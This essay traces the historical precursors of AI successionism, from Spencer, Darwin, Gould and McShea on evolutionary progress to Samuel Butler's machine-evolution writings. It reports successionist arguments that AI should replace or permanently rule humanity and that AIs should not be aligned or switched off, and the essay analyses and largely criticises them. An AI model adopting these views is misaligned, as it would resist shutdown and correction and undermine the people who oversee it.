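# Evolutionary, Nietzschean and cosmist precursors of the idea of machine successors

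## What succession means and what makes a thinker a precursor

Successionism is the view that it would be good for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the leading form of life or mind, or at least that people should not resist if this happens. The name is recent, but many of the ideas behind it are older. Nineteenth-century writers argued over whether evolution progresses towards better beings and whether machines evolve. Later, philosophers, Russian visionaries, a Jesuit palaeontologist and several novelists asked what might come after present humanity. Some of these people looked forward to some kind of successor, while others opposed the idea.

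The best-known statement of the present view is available only at second hand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a summer night's argument in which Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called the entrepreneur Elon Musk "specieist" for treating some life forms as inferior just because they were based on silicon rather than carbon. Musk told the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI. He dated the exchange to 2015, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* gives a fuller version, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page replied that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Neither witness is neutral. Tegmark had co-founded an institute that campaigns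 for AI safety, and Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Page as calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but those words are Tegmark's summary of what Page thought. Still, both men report the insult, and Tegmark published his account nine years before the trial.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued from four premises: no single authority or consensus governs how humanity runs the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power. He concluded that succession will follow, either to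 AI or to people augmented by AI. These premises concern what will happen and do not show that it would be good. Sutton has other arguments for that. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button for switching off a misbehaving child. As for AIs wiping out humanity, he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". *What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. In *The future of AI*, a talk given in February 2026, he called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

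In his interview series "Worthy Successor", Dan Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, asks which posthuman intelligences ought to steer the future after us. He held a symposium on the same theme in 2025. Not every guest shares his premise; one treats AI as a set of tools that might make people wiser. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with a similar objection from Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. It describes successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir", think it wrong to restrain the machines or even to align them with human values, and would hand over the world even if that meant human extinction.

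### Succession and its neighbours

Succession means that humanity loses its place as the leading form of life or mind and another kind of being takes it.

Human extinction without a successor meets only half of that condition. Truthdig distinguishes the technologists from two older groups who would accept human extinction but don't want a successor: philosophical pessimists, who think that human life contains too much suffering, and radical environmentalists, who want to save the rest of the biosphere from us.

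Enhancing existing people is harder to distinguish from succession. Émile Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), argues that most of the technologists who look forward to posthumans (beings whose capacities far exceed ours) hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Successionists instead want to build new minds from scratch and let them displace us. Torres does not count Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a successionist, because Altman expects people to survive by merging with the machines. But Torres doubts that the difference will help the rest of us much. Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would be useless to them and would still consume resources, so the "coexistence view" would turn into the "replacement view". Torres may well be right, although people do spend money on preserving many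 species they have no use for. Either way, this is a claim about the consequences of enhancement, and someone can want a longer life and a sharper mind without wanting other people to be replaced.

Every generation gives way to its children, but this does not count as succession because the children are the same kind of being as their parents. Sutton's comparison draws on this case, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec when he called future machines our "mind children". The comparison suggests that we should feel a parent's pride in the machines and accept a parent's duty to let go. Opponents dispute whether it also carries over whatever makes giving way bearable to parents. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), replies that most people want their actual children to inherit the future, and that successionism denies them this. Very slow evolution is a borderline case. If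 our descendants ten million years from now are no longer human, a different kind of being will hold our place, but each generation will have given way only to its own children.

The word "extinction" is ambiguous. In the narrow sense it means the end of *Homo sapiens*. But transhumanists, who want to use technology to exceed the present limits of human nature, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often use "humanity" to include posthuman descendants as well. Truthdig's example is the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks preventing human extinction among the most urgent tasks and also writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is" might squander our legacy. These views are consistent if "humanity" includes posthuman descendants, but if it means only our species, Ord might seem to be defending it while preparing for its departure. The same ambiguity arises with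 any older author who writes about the survival of mankind.

### Who steers and whose experience counts

Critics writing in 2026 distinguish two kinds of successionism. Control succession means that AI systems, acting on their own judgement, replace humans in making the decisions that shape the world and perhaps individual lives too. Experiential succession means that humans are no longer the beings whose experience matters. On that view, a universe with AIs but no people or other organic life could have moral worth and might even be better than ours.

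Control can pass to machines without anyone dying. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expects a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over people permanently. He told her that he would prefer another outcome, but feared this one less than everyone dying. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI permanent control, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. The estimate deserves some caution, since Teslo opposes the idea and had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or his company favours a handover, but Williams infers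 otherwise from Amodei's writings and other Anthropic leaders' statements.

Experiential succession brings control succession with it, because no humans remain to steer. The exception would be machines that go on carrying out the wishes of the dead. But a human population could live on for ages under control succession alone, comfortable and powerless. Control succession also has mild forms. Many people might let an incorruptible program run a procurement office but would be horrified by anything further.

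### The four claims

Successionism in its full form combines four claims:

1. Replacement: another kind of being takes our place.
2. Machinery: that being is a machine.
3. Ranking: it is higher or better than we are.
4. Welcome: we should accept its coming or help it along.

A person can hold some of these views without the others. Musk told the court that AI "could kill us all" and called Page's indifference to the prospect insane. So he takes seriously the possibility that machines will replace humans, but rejects the idea that we should welcome it.

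Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the step from ranking machines above humans to welcoming them as successors. "Higher" may mean more powerful, more complex, more intelligent or morally better, and writers easily slip from one meaning to another. A chess program can beat every living player, but nobody proposes that it should replace humanity. Even if machines were morally better than us, the conclusion that they should take our place would need a further premise, since we do not ordinarily think that a family must give up its home to a kinder one.

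Inevitability is not on the list because people give it as a reason for the fourth claim. Sutton does this, as do effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development and appeal to thermodynamics. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who hold that the only real choice is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Even if they are right and resistance is futile, that doesn't make the outcome good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make death good. Someone who accepts the forecast can still mourn, delay, or try to influence what kind of successor arrives.

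### Precursors, influence and likeness

In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then makes way for the main system. Torres, in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), reports that many readers took this as a wish to see machines replace our species, though six months earlier Musk had presented himself in court as humanity's defender. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Since Musk's contemporaries cannot settle what he meant by one sentence, sentences from 1863 or 1883 need even more careful interpretation.

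In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner warned that historians who approach old texts with a modern doctrine in mind tend to find it there. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who remarked on the ruler's executive role and the people's power to legislate. Later scholars debated whether Marsilius held the doctrine of the separation of powers, although the discussions that produced it began some two centuries after his death. Skinner also objected to confusing an act's later significance with what the person who did it intended. Petrarch's climb up Mont Ventoux may, in retrospect, have opened the Renaissance, but Petrarch cannot have climbed it for that purpose. Skinner held that any account of what an author meant must be one the author could have been brought to accept as correct.

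A thinker counts as claiming that machines would take our place only if he wrote that they would. Showing that his theory could be extended to machines is not evidence that he believed this. The rule can seem too strict, because arguments have consequences that their authors never noticed. Later readers may fairly point these out, as long as they take responsibility for the inference.

A precursor is an earlier thinker who held one or more of the four claims, whether or not anyone later read him. Showing influence requires separate evidence that a later writer read, cited or learned from the earlier one. Without such evidence, we can say only that their ideas are alike. Skinner set a stricter standard, requiring that the two doctrines be really alike, that the later writer had no other source for the idea, and that coincidence be improbable. Few claims of influence in intellectual history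 would meet these conditions.

Kulveit's essay contains examples of both influence and likeness. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" has a passage on beauty and struggle that reworks lines by the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Andreessen himself introduces the passage as a paraphrase of an older manifesto, so the influence is acknowledged. Kulveit also hears Nietzsche in "many such memes", but he doesn't say who took what from which book, so this is only likeness so far. His general theory gives us reason to expect much likeness without influence. He argues that cultural evolution recombines available ideas until some mixture relieves a widespread discomfort, in this case the discomfort of building something that may be disastrous. Two people under the same strain could arrive at similar mixtures independently. He deliberately leaves individuals largely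 out of his account, so we can't use it to determine what any one of them had read. The ancestry of successionism also doesn't settle whether it is true.

### Three ideas from biology

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace made the theory of natural selection public in 1858. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and the organisms whose traits better suit their surroundings leave more offspring, so those traits spread. The process has no foresight, and "fitter" means only better suited to a particular place and time.

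Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, is the passing on of traits that a parent acquires during life. For example, a blacksmith's son would be born with the strong arms his father developed at work. Biologists gave it up as the normal mechanism of bodily inheritance, but it describes tools fairly well, because an engineer can build this year's improvement directly into next year's model.

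The old idea of the chain of being ranks everything that exists, from stones through plants, animals and humans up to the angels and God. In its classical form, nothing moved from one rank to the next. In the eighteenth century some writers began to read the ranking as a sequence in time, in which lower forms came before higher ones. On this reading, humans could have successors as well as angels above them.

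## The belief that evolution makes progress

Evolutionary progressivism is the belief that evolution tends to produce higher or better beings. It draws on the later form of the chain of being, in which the ranks of beings appear in sequence over time. Anyone who accepts it has some reason to expect a being above humanity, and perhaps to welcome one, even without any argument about machines.

The belief combines three claims: that life changes in some direction over long periods, that the direction is towards greater complexity, and that greater complexity is better. Fossils provide some evidence about the first two claims but not the third. The philosopher Timothy Shanahan (2012), in *Evolutionary Progress*, argues that careful definitions of "direction" and "improvement" would settle much but not all of the dispute, and that a moderate belief in progress would survive.

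### Spencer, Darwin and Julian Huxley

In 1857, two years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer published *Progress*, an essay which argued that everything develops the way an embryo does. A fertilised egg looks nearly uniform, but its parts become unlike one another and divide into further unlike parts until they form an animal with organs. Spencer took this description from the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer. In the text that Fordham University reprints, he wrote that "this law of organic progress is the law of all progress", and applied it to the Earth, species, governments, trades, languages and the arts. In each he found a change from the homogeneous (uniform) to the heterogeneous (varied). He proposed that this happens because every force has more than one effect. A lit candle, for example, produces heat, light, gases and currents of air, and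 each of these has several effects of its own, so differences multiply.

Spencer began his essay by asking readers to set aside human benefit and consider what progress is in itself. By the end he was calling progress "a beneficent necessity", though he had argued at length only that it was necessary and had given hardly any argument that it was good.

Darwin wavered on whether evolution makes progress. In a notebook he began in 1837, he asked whether species progress as they change, and answered that "the simplest cannot help becoming more complicated" (quoted in Shanahan 2009, *Is Evolution Progressive?*). But in the same notebook he wrote that it is absurd to call one animal higher than another, since we give first place to intellect and a bee would no doubt give it to instinct. Later, in the margin of his copy of *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous bestseller on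 evolution published in 1844, he told himself never to use the words "higher" and "lower".

Darwin nevertheless wrote in the *Origin* that each period's inhabitants had beaten their predecessors and were "in so far, higher in the scale of nature", a passage the biologist Daniel McShea quotes in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996). The words "in so far" limit "higher" to mean only that the later forms had won. In the third edition (1861) Darwin added that natural selection does not necessarily involve progressive development. He had studied barnacles for eight years and knew of species whose males had shrunk to little more than a bag of sperm. In 1872 he told the American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt that he could not avoid the conviction that living things have no innate tendency to progress. These statements are more consistent than they seem, because Darwin thought that competition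 often produces improvement but did not believe in an inner force that guarantees it.

The British biologist Julian Huxley wanted a definition of progress that did not depend on taste. In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), he defined it as a rise in the upper level of living things' control over their environment and independence of it. He distinguished this from specialisation, which fits a lineage to one way of life and closes off others. He concluded that, by this standard, only the human line could still advance. He also drew practical conclusions, chiefly in eugenics. But this measure of progress still depends on what we choose to count. A bacterial spore that survives boiling, for example, could also be called independent of its environment. McShea describes rankings like Huxley's as crudely anthropocentric, since they order organisms roughly by their likeness to us.

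### How complexity can rise without a push

The earliest organisms were simpler than an oak or an octopus, so the maximum complexity of life has risen. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this could happen even if nothing pushes life towards complexity. He wrote in Scientific American in 1994 that life begins next to a "left wall", the least complexity that a living thing can have. From there, some lineages wander towards greater complexity. Many others become simpler, but this is less noticeable because simple organisms already exist. Bacteria have remained the most common form of life throughout.

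A random walk shows how large this effect can be. Give a lineage a complexity score of zero and toss a fair coin at each step. Heads adds one and tails subtracts one, except that a lineage at zero has to step up. This walk has the same spread of scores as the distance from the start in an ordinary walk with no wall. In the ordinary walk, the position after *n* steps is a sum of *n* independent moves of +1 or −1. Its average is zero, its variance is *n*, and its standard deviation is therefore √*n*. For large *n* the positions follow a bell curve closely, and the average distance from the centre of a bell curve is its standard deviation times √(2/π). The average score is therefore about

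√(2*n*/π),

or roughly 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000, although the coin never favours heads.

The distribution of scores is lopsided. After 10,000 steps half the lineages score below about 67, lineages are still most common near the wall, and about one in twenty has passed 200. Gould described much the same pattern, with bacteria at one end and a thin tail of complicated creatures at the other. The average also rises more slowly over time, since a hundred times as many steps raise it only tenfold. By contrast, the bias of a coin that came up heads 51% of the time would alone add about 200 in 10,000 steps, and would keep adding at the same rate.

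So a rising average or maximum is evidence neither for nor against an upward push. Gould sometimes claimed more than his argument allowed, as when he said in *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001) that "There is no progress in evolution". Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), by a critic who had exchanged hostile reviews with him, notes that his position had softened by *Full House* (1996). In that book he accepted that the complexity of the most complex species may tend to grow, and that average complexity may have grown too, but he denied that this was progress, on the grounds that the growth was random.

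The steps of each lineage are random, but the spread of the whole group is quite predictable. If enough lineages wander for long enough, and nothing caps their complexity, some will almost certainly become more complex than any before them. Gould's argument therefore still allows that something more complex than today's organisms may appear, but it removes any reason to think that a particular lineage, such as ours, is on its way there.

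*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* objects that natural selection would act on any lasting increase in complexity, so organisms cannot become complex just by a random walk. Selection surely does act on such changes, but it may favour more parts in one lineage and fewer in another. If it does each about equally often, the increases and decreases will balance, and the group's members will still spread out in complexity as if by coin tosses.

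### McShea's tests

McShea gave biologists a way to check Gould's argument by distinguishing passive trends from driven ones. In a passive trend, lineages spread away from a lower limit, as in the coin-tossing example. A driven trend is a bias towards increase across lineages.

McShea first defined the complexity of a system as the number of different types of parts or interactions it has, whether or not they do anything useful. By this definition a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. Ignoring usefulness keeps investigators from assuming in advance that capable creatures like us must be complex. He also treated parts and interactions separately, and for each he distinguished the number of types from the number of nested levels. These four kinds of complexity need not rise together, and he doubted that anyone could combine them into a useful overall score.

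One test looks at the simplest members of a group. If even they become more complex as the group diversifies, the trend is probably driven. If they stay equally simple, the test is inconclusive, because a weak bias toward complexity may also leave some lineages simple. *Evolutionary Trends*, an article in the journal *Evolution: Education and Outreach*, notes that the minimum complexity can also rise because the simpler branches happen to die out.

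The other test compares ancestors with their descendants. Increases in complexity should outnumber decreases if the trend is driven, and the two should be about equal if it is passive. As *Evolutionary Trends* explains, the ancestor must be well above the lower limit of complexity, because the descendants of a very simple creature will probably be more complex under either hypothesis.

McShea applied this second test to backbones, which consist of repeated parts that are easy to compare. A backbone counts as more complex the more its vertebrae differ from one another. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, he measured vertebrae along six dimensions, such as length and thickness, in squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins, and compared them with those of relatives from about 30 million years earlier. Pobojewski reports in *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher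 says* that the comparison included about thirty modern mammals. Most comparisons showed no significant change. In the rest, descendants were as likely to be less complex than their ancestors as more complex.

Yet mammal backbones are clearly more varied than those of fish. McShea measured that difference too, and inferred a real increase in the average for vertebrates. Backbones therefore seem to have grown more complex over their whole history without any bias that the ancestor–descendant comparison could detect, as Gould's model allows. But McShea had few significant changes to count, so he could have missed a bias, just as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will usually pass for fair in thirty tosses. He also acknowledged that he had studied only one organ in one group.

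George Boyajian and Tim Lutz obtained a similar result from ammonoids, extinct molluscs with coiled, chambered shells. The chamber walls left wavy lines on the shell, and Boyajian and Lutz measured how convoluted these lines were in 615 genera. Later ammonoids had the most intricate lines, but complexity was no more likely to increase than to decrease from ancestor to descendant. To check whether complexity helped, they also compared how long the genera lasted, which is a narrow sense of "better" but one of the few that anyone has measured. Genera with elaborate walls lasted no longer than the others.

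In aquatic arthropods, however, the number of different types of leg rose over roughly the first half of the past 540 million years, and for a time even the minimum number rose, which suggests a driven trend. After reviewing the available studies in 1996, McShea professed an "emphatic agnosticism" about whether complexity had increased in animals as a whole. He thought at least some kinds of complexity had probably increased, but he considered the sample too small to accept or reject the traditional view. He also knew of no reliable evidence that humans are especially complex. The human brain is presumably extraordinary in some respect, but so are the branching tentacles of certain marine worms, and nobody has a common scale for comparing them.

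### What later studies found

Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, re-examined the backbone with better fossils, from fifteen extinct forerunners of mammals, along with thirty-five living mammals. They compared seven models of how its complexity might have changed. Both the random walk and the steady upward trend fitted badly. The best model had two steps, one at the origin of the cynodonts, the group from which mammals came, and another within the placental mammals. Between steps, complexity stayed around a typical level. Jones and colleagues suggest that greater stamina may have prompted the change, since the cynodont step coincides with signs of a faster metabolism. If they are right, "passive or driven?" was too coarse a question for this case, because complexity was driven up on particular occasions and for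 particular reasons. That makes it hard to predict the next step from the earlier ones.

Other work has strengthened the case for some bias toward greater complexity. In several lineages of crustaceans, complexity rose as new species formed. Jones and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a long-term trend driven by selection. Across more than a thousand living mammal species, reconstructed increases in the complexity of vertebral counts outnumber decreases, although passive spread explains most of the overall pattern.

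Even a driven trend need not mean that complexity is useful. In *The Evolution of Complexity Without Natural Selection*, McShea (2004) argued that the parts of an organism tend to become more different from one another simply because each accumulates its own variations, just as identical fence posts grow more varied as they weather. Selection may oppose this tendency or add to it. McShea, who also wrote the backbone study, thus came to defend an upward tendency after all, but one that gives no reason to admire its products.

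The most recent survey of the limits of complexity, *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026), compared the outlines of 944 organisms from 839 living species, from bacteria to trees, with 15,389 artificial shapes. The organisms took up only about 0.04% of the range that the artificial shapes covered, and they avoided the most irregular forms. Dera and colleagues attribute this to physics, metabolism and development, and suggest that random mutation also favours simple forms because these need less genetic information. In their view, maximum complexity can still rise, because complex forms can keep appearing while remaining rare. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, a study of simple creatures that evolve inside a computer program, gives one reason complex forms can keep appearing.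 Any particular complex form is less likely to arise than a particular simple one, but there are far more possible complex forms. Dera and colleagues measured only living species, so they could not observe a trend directly, and they report no consensus on why maximum complexity has grown.

### Dawkins on adaptation and Conway Morris on convergence

Complexity may be the wrong thing to measure. *Possible largest-scale trends in organismal evolution* (McShea, 1998) reviewed eight properties that might be increasing, including body size, the intensity of energy use and how well organisms are adapted.

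In *Human chauvinism* (1997), his review of *Full House*, Richard Dawkins agreed with Gould that people should not measure other species by their nearness to us. But he thought Gould had defeated a weak idea of progress and ignored a good one. Dawkins defined progress as adaptation, in which a lineage accumulates features that work together and suit its way of life better and better. An eye is the kind of feature he had in mind. No single mutation produces a working eye, so it must have evolved through a long series of small changes that tended to improve it. Predators and prey drive such improvements in each other, because slow cheetahs go hungry when gazelles become faster, and slow gazelles die when cheetahs become faster.

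I think Dawkins's argument succeeds for organs like the eye, and a coin-tossing model of total complexity does nothing to refute it.

 

Progress in Dawkins's sense, however, is improvement at a particular job, and it gives us no way to rank one lineage above another, such as humans above tapeworms. A tapeworm's ancestors became steadily better at living in intestines, partly by losing the gut they no longer needed. Cheetahs and gazelles both improve, but their gains cancel out, so neither is necessarily safer than its ancestors were.

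The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris defended a stronger kind of direction. Gould had argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life were replayed from an early point, chance events would change its course and nothing like us would appear. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris replied with cases of convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes, bats and dolphins both find prey by echo, and apes, dolphins and crows each became clever separately. If lineages keep arriving at the same few solutions, he argued, then chance affects how evolution reaches its results more than what those results are, and something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

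The many examples weaken Gould's claim that almost everything depends on accident. They are less persuasive as evidence that evolution was likely to produce something like us. Crows are clever, but only one lineage in nearly four billion years has built telescopes. The convergent species also share ancestors, and therefore many genes, so they are not fully independent trials. Gould himself complained, in an interview on PBS's *Stephen Jay Gould*, that the history of life gives us only one experiment. Convergent evolution can also remove complex traits, as it has in the many cave fish that lost their eyes. A recurring result is one that evolution can reach easily, but it isn't necessarily an improvement.

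### Whether higher means better

Even if the evidence had shown that every lineage became more complex every million years, the claim that this is good would still need an argument. McShea (2023) points out in *Evolutionary Success* that "success" is a value term. Values imply a standard, which evolution doesn't supply.

T. H. Huxley had done more than anyone to win acceptance for Darwin's theory in Britain, so his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics" carried added force. He began from the struggle for existence, which he called the cosmic process. It produced our sympathy but also our greed and violence, so the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does. Huxley argued that evolution may explain how we came to have both good and bad tendencies, but not why we should prefer the good ones.

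Huxley then blamed the word "fittest" for much of the confusion, because it suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic organisms like those that turn snow red. He concluded that society improves by replacing the struggle with something else and by fitting as many people as possible to survive, so ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process. In an introduction he added the next year, he compared society to a garden, which lasts only while the gardener holds back the wild growth outside.

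Critics answered that gardeners are part of nature too, and Huxley had already granted in a note that ethical life is, strictly speaking, part of the general process of evolution. This concession does little to weaken his argument, because if kindness and cruelty both evolved, the fact that something evolved is no reason to approve of it.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903), with Spencer as a principal target. He argued that if "good" meant "more evolved", then asking whether more evolved things are good would be the same as asking whether more evolved things are more evolved. But people who understand both expressions can disagree about the first question, and nobody could disagree about the second, so the expressions have different meanings. Moore thought the same test would defeat any attempt to define "good" by a natural property,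 and he called the mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

He next argued from biology that the "fittest" are only those fittest to survive, so other conditions might favour forms that we would call lower. Even if later forms have usually been higher so far, no law of nature guarantees that this will continue.

Moore then turned to *The Data of Ethics* (1879), where Spencer wrote that conduct gains ethical sanction as it evolves away from conflict and towards cooperation. Spencer also held that life is worth living only if it brings more pleasure than pain. Moore thought that Spencer had never worked out how these two ideas fit together. If more evolved conduct is better just because it is more evolved, Spencer commits the fallacy. If it is better because it brings more pleasure, then pleasure is the standard, and evolution is at most a clue to where pleasure can be found. Spencer would then have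 to show both that more evolved beings enjoy a greater surplus of pleasure and that pleasure is what matters.

Moore's test is weaker than he believed. Someone who knows the word "water" can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, so "good" and "more evolved" might too. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, whereas the tapeworm seems to be evidence against the claim that goodness is the same thing as being more evolved, because it is more evolved than its free-living ancestors but not obviously better.

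Evolutionists can reply best by no longer defining good in terms of evolution and instead stating openly what they value. Julian Huxley came close to this in his 1943 Oxford lecture, which answered his grandfather's. If understanding, affection and rich experience are good for reasons independent of evolution, then the history of life includes real progress, because the Earth had none of them four billion years ago and has a great deal now. That would be so even if the trend behind it was entirely passive, and neither T. H. Huxley nor Moore gave any reason to deny it.

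This is a respectable form of progressivism, but its ethical conclusions depend entirely on its value premise. Under that premise, understanding and experience matter wherever they occur, including in the beings that already have them. Complexity alone adds no value under it, so a successor with more parts and more power but no experience would be a loss.

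## Samuel Butler's argument that machines evolve

Within four years of the publication of Darwin's *Origin*, Samuel Butler (1835–1902), a sheep farmer in New Zealand, had applied its theory to machines. Butler had left England after deciding against a career in the Church, and he read Darwin on a sheep run some ninety miles from Christchurch. In 1862 he explained natural selection in a dialogue for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin came across the dialogue without knowing who had written it and recommended it to an English editor as a "clear and accurate" view of his theory, in a note reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

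The American botanist Asa Gray compared inventions with species before Butler did. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, quotes Gray's use of boats in 1860 to explain Darwin's theory. Owners alter their boats, keep the best ones for each purpose and stop using the others, so one primitive boat gives rise to skiffs, sloops and scows. But Gray wrote that boats would pass on their variations "if boats could engender", a condition Butler treated as a temporary difficulty.

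### The letter of 1863

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press on 13 June 1863, as a letter signed "Cellarius". Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines descend, with changes, from earlier machines, and the lever is the ancestor of them all.
2. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals.
3. Machines change far faster than living things do. Butler's evidence was the distance between a lever and the engines of the Great Eastern, the giant steamship of the day.
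4. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power will be to machines what intellect has been to us.
5. Machines will therefore come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

Butler called the new kingdom "mechanical life". He argued that machines were now following animals, as animals had followed plants and plants had followed minerals, and that existing machines were only crude early forms of this life.

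Butler's evidence for descent was the small bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad, flat base there so that the hot bowl could rest on a table without marking it. In later pipes, the base had shrunk to a bump too small for that purpose. Darwin had likewise used rudimentary organs as evidence of descent, since a useless part can be explained as a leftover from an ancestor that needed it. Butler admitted that such leftovers are rarer in machines than in living things, and suggested that this is because people remove them sooner than nature does.

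Butler used the watch to show that machines can become smaller as they advance. The watch developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and is no worse for being small. Butler compared this with the vertebrates, some of whose early forms were much larger than their more highly organised descendants. He added that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

Once the machines rule, Butler continued, people will be to them what horses and dogs are to us. The machines will treat us kindly because they will need us to feed them, mend them and deliver their young, and we will probably be better off than in our "present wild state". In support, he claimed that our eating of meat has on the whole made the lower animals happier, though he presumably expected readers to doubt that the animals would agree. His praise of the machines as our moral superiors, free from envy, avarice,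 ambition and guilt, is similarly ironic, since any inanimate object is free from these.

Butler then demanded "war to the death" against every machine, without exception, and a return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he took that as proof that our servitude had already begun. But we can depend on something, as we do on water, without being its servants.

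Of the four claims, Cellarius thus makes the first three and refuses only the welcome. What he foresees is control succession without extinction.

### What *Erewhon* adds

Butler went back to England in 1864 and the next year expanded the letter into "The Mechanical Creation" for a London paper. Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, notes that this version drops the call for war and predicts that human interests will still be served after the machines take over. Butler took up the idea of war against machines again in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator crosses a mountain range, finds a people who long ago destroyed their advanced machinery, and translates the treatise that persuaded them to do so.

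The treatise's author answers an objection that Cellarius ignored, that machines are not conscious. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of the three chapters on the treatise, he replies that a mollusc doesn't have much consciousness either, and that having little now does not guarantee that machines won't have more later. He asks the reader to imagine someone ignorant of science looking at the Earth when it was still a hot ball with a cooling crust. That observer would have been wrongly certain that nothing conscious could come from it.

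He then argues that conscious machines can't be ruled out in advance, whether or not plants are conscious. A plant that closes on flies but ignores raindrops, or a potato that sends its shoots across a dark cellar towards the window, appears to know its own interest. If this counts as a low degree of consciousness, the higher machines may have the germs of it too. If plants are merely mechanical, then on the theory of evolution conscious humans descend from things that had no consciousness, and consciousness could arise that way again.

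This is a good argument that conscious machines are possible, but it gives no reason to expect them. For that, the author relies on how fast machines have developed. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and compares this with the progress machines have made in the last thousand. If the world lasts another twenty million years, he asks, what will machines not become?

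In the concluding chapter, *The Machines*, the author answers the objection that a steam engine has no will of its own by arguing that its driver has none either. The driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but he pleases to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys them because they supply him with food and warmth, much as he supplies the engine with coal and water. This argument narrows the gap between people and machines only by denying that people have a will of their own. A determinist can accept this and still think that being conscious of one's wants is a large difference, which the author himself concedes for the present.

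Cellarius had admitted that machines cannot yet breed. The Erewhonian author replies that they already breed collectively. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes how he compares a complicated machine to a city or society and asks how many machines were made without the help of other machines. Clover depends on bees for pollination, and only some ants in a colony breed, yet nobody denies that clover and ants reproduce. On this view, a machine needn't make a complete copy of itself, so long as machines as a group keep making more machines.

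His most original addition is the argument that people have come to depend on machines. The machines, he writes, have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". People adopted steam because it was profitable, and the population then grew to what steam could support. Taking steam away now would be like doubling the population overnight with no more food. Each buyer made a sensible choice, but together, without anyone intending it, they created a society that could no longer give up steam. A biologist who measured success by numbers would call this a partnership, since the human population has grown. It looks like parasitism only to someone who thinks, as this author does, that people have given up something more valuable than food.

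He expects little resistance. He predicts that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at lower prices, and that the change will be too gradual to shock anyone. He even presents the case for acquiescence at some length, including the kindly masters and contented livestock of the 1863 letter, before rejecting it with horror. His peculiar reason is that the thought of another kind of being surpassing his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his remotest ancestors were not human. He would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of his ancestors was not human.

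Darwin's readers in 1872 did believe that they had non-human ancestors, and most had not lost their self-respect over it. Butler therefore gave the chief opponent of machine succession a reason that Butler's own belief in evolution had already undermined. This makes it hard to read either side of the treatise as his own opinion, though it doesn't show that he favoured the machines.

### Machines as limbs

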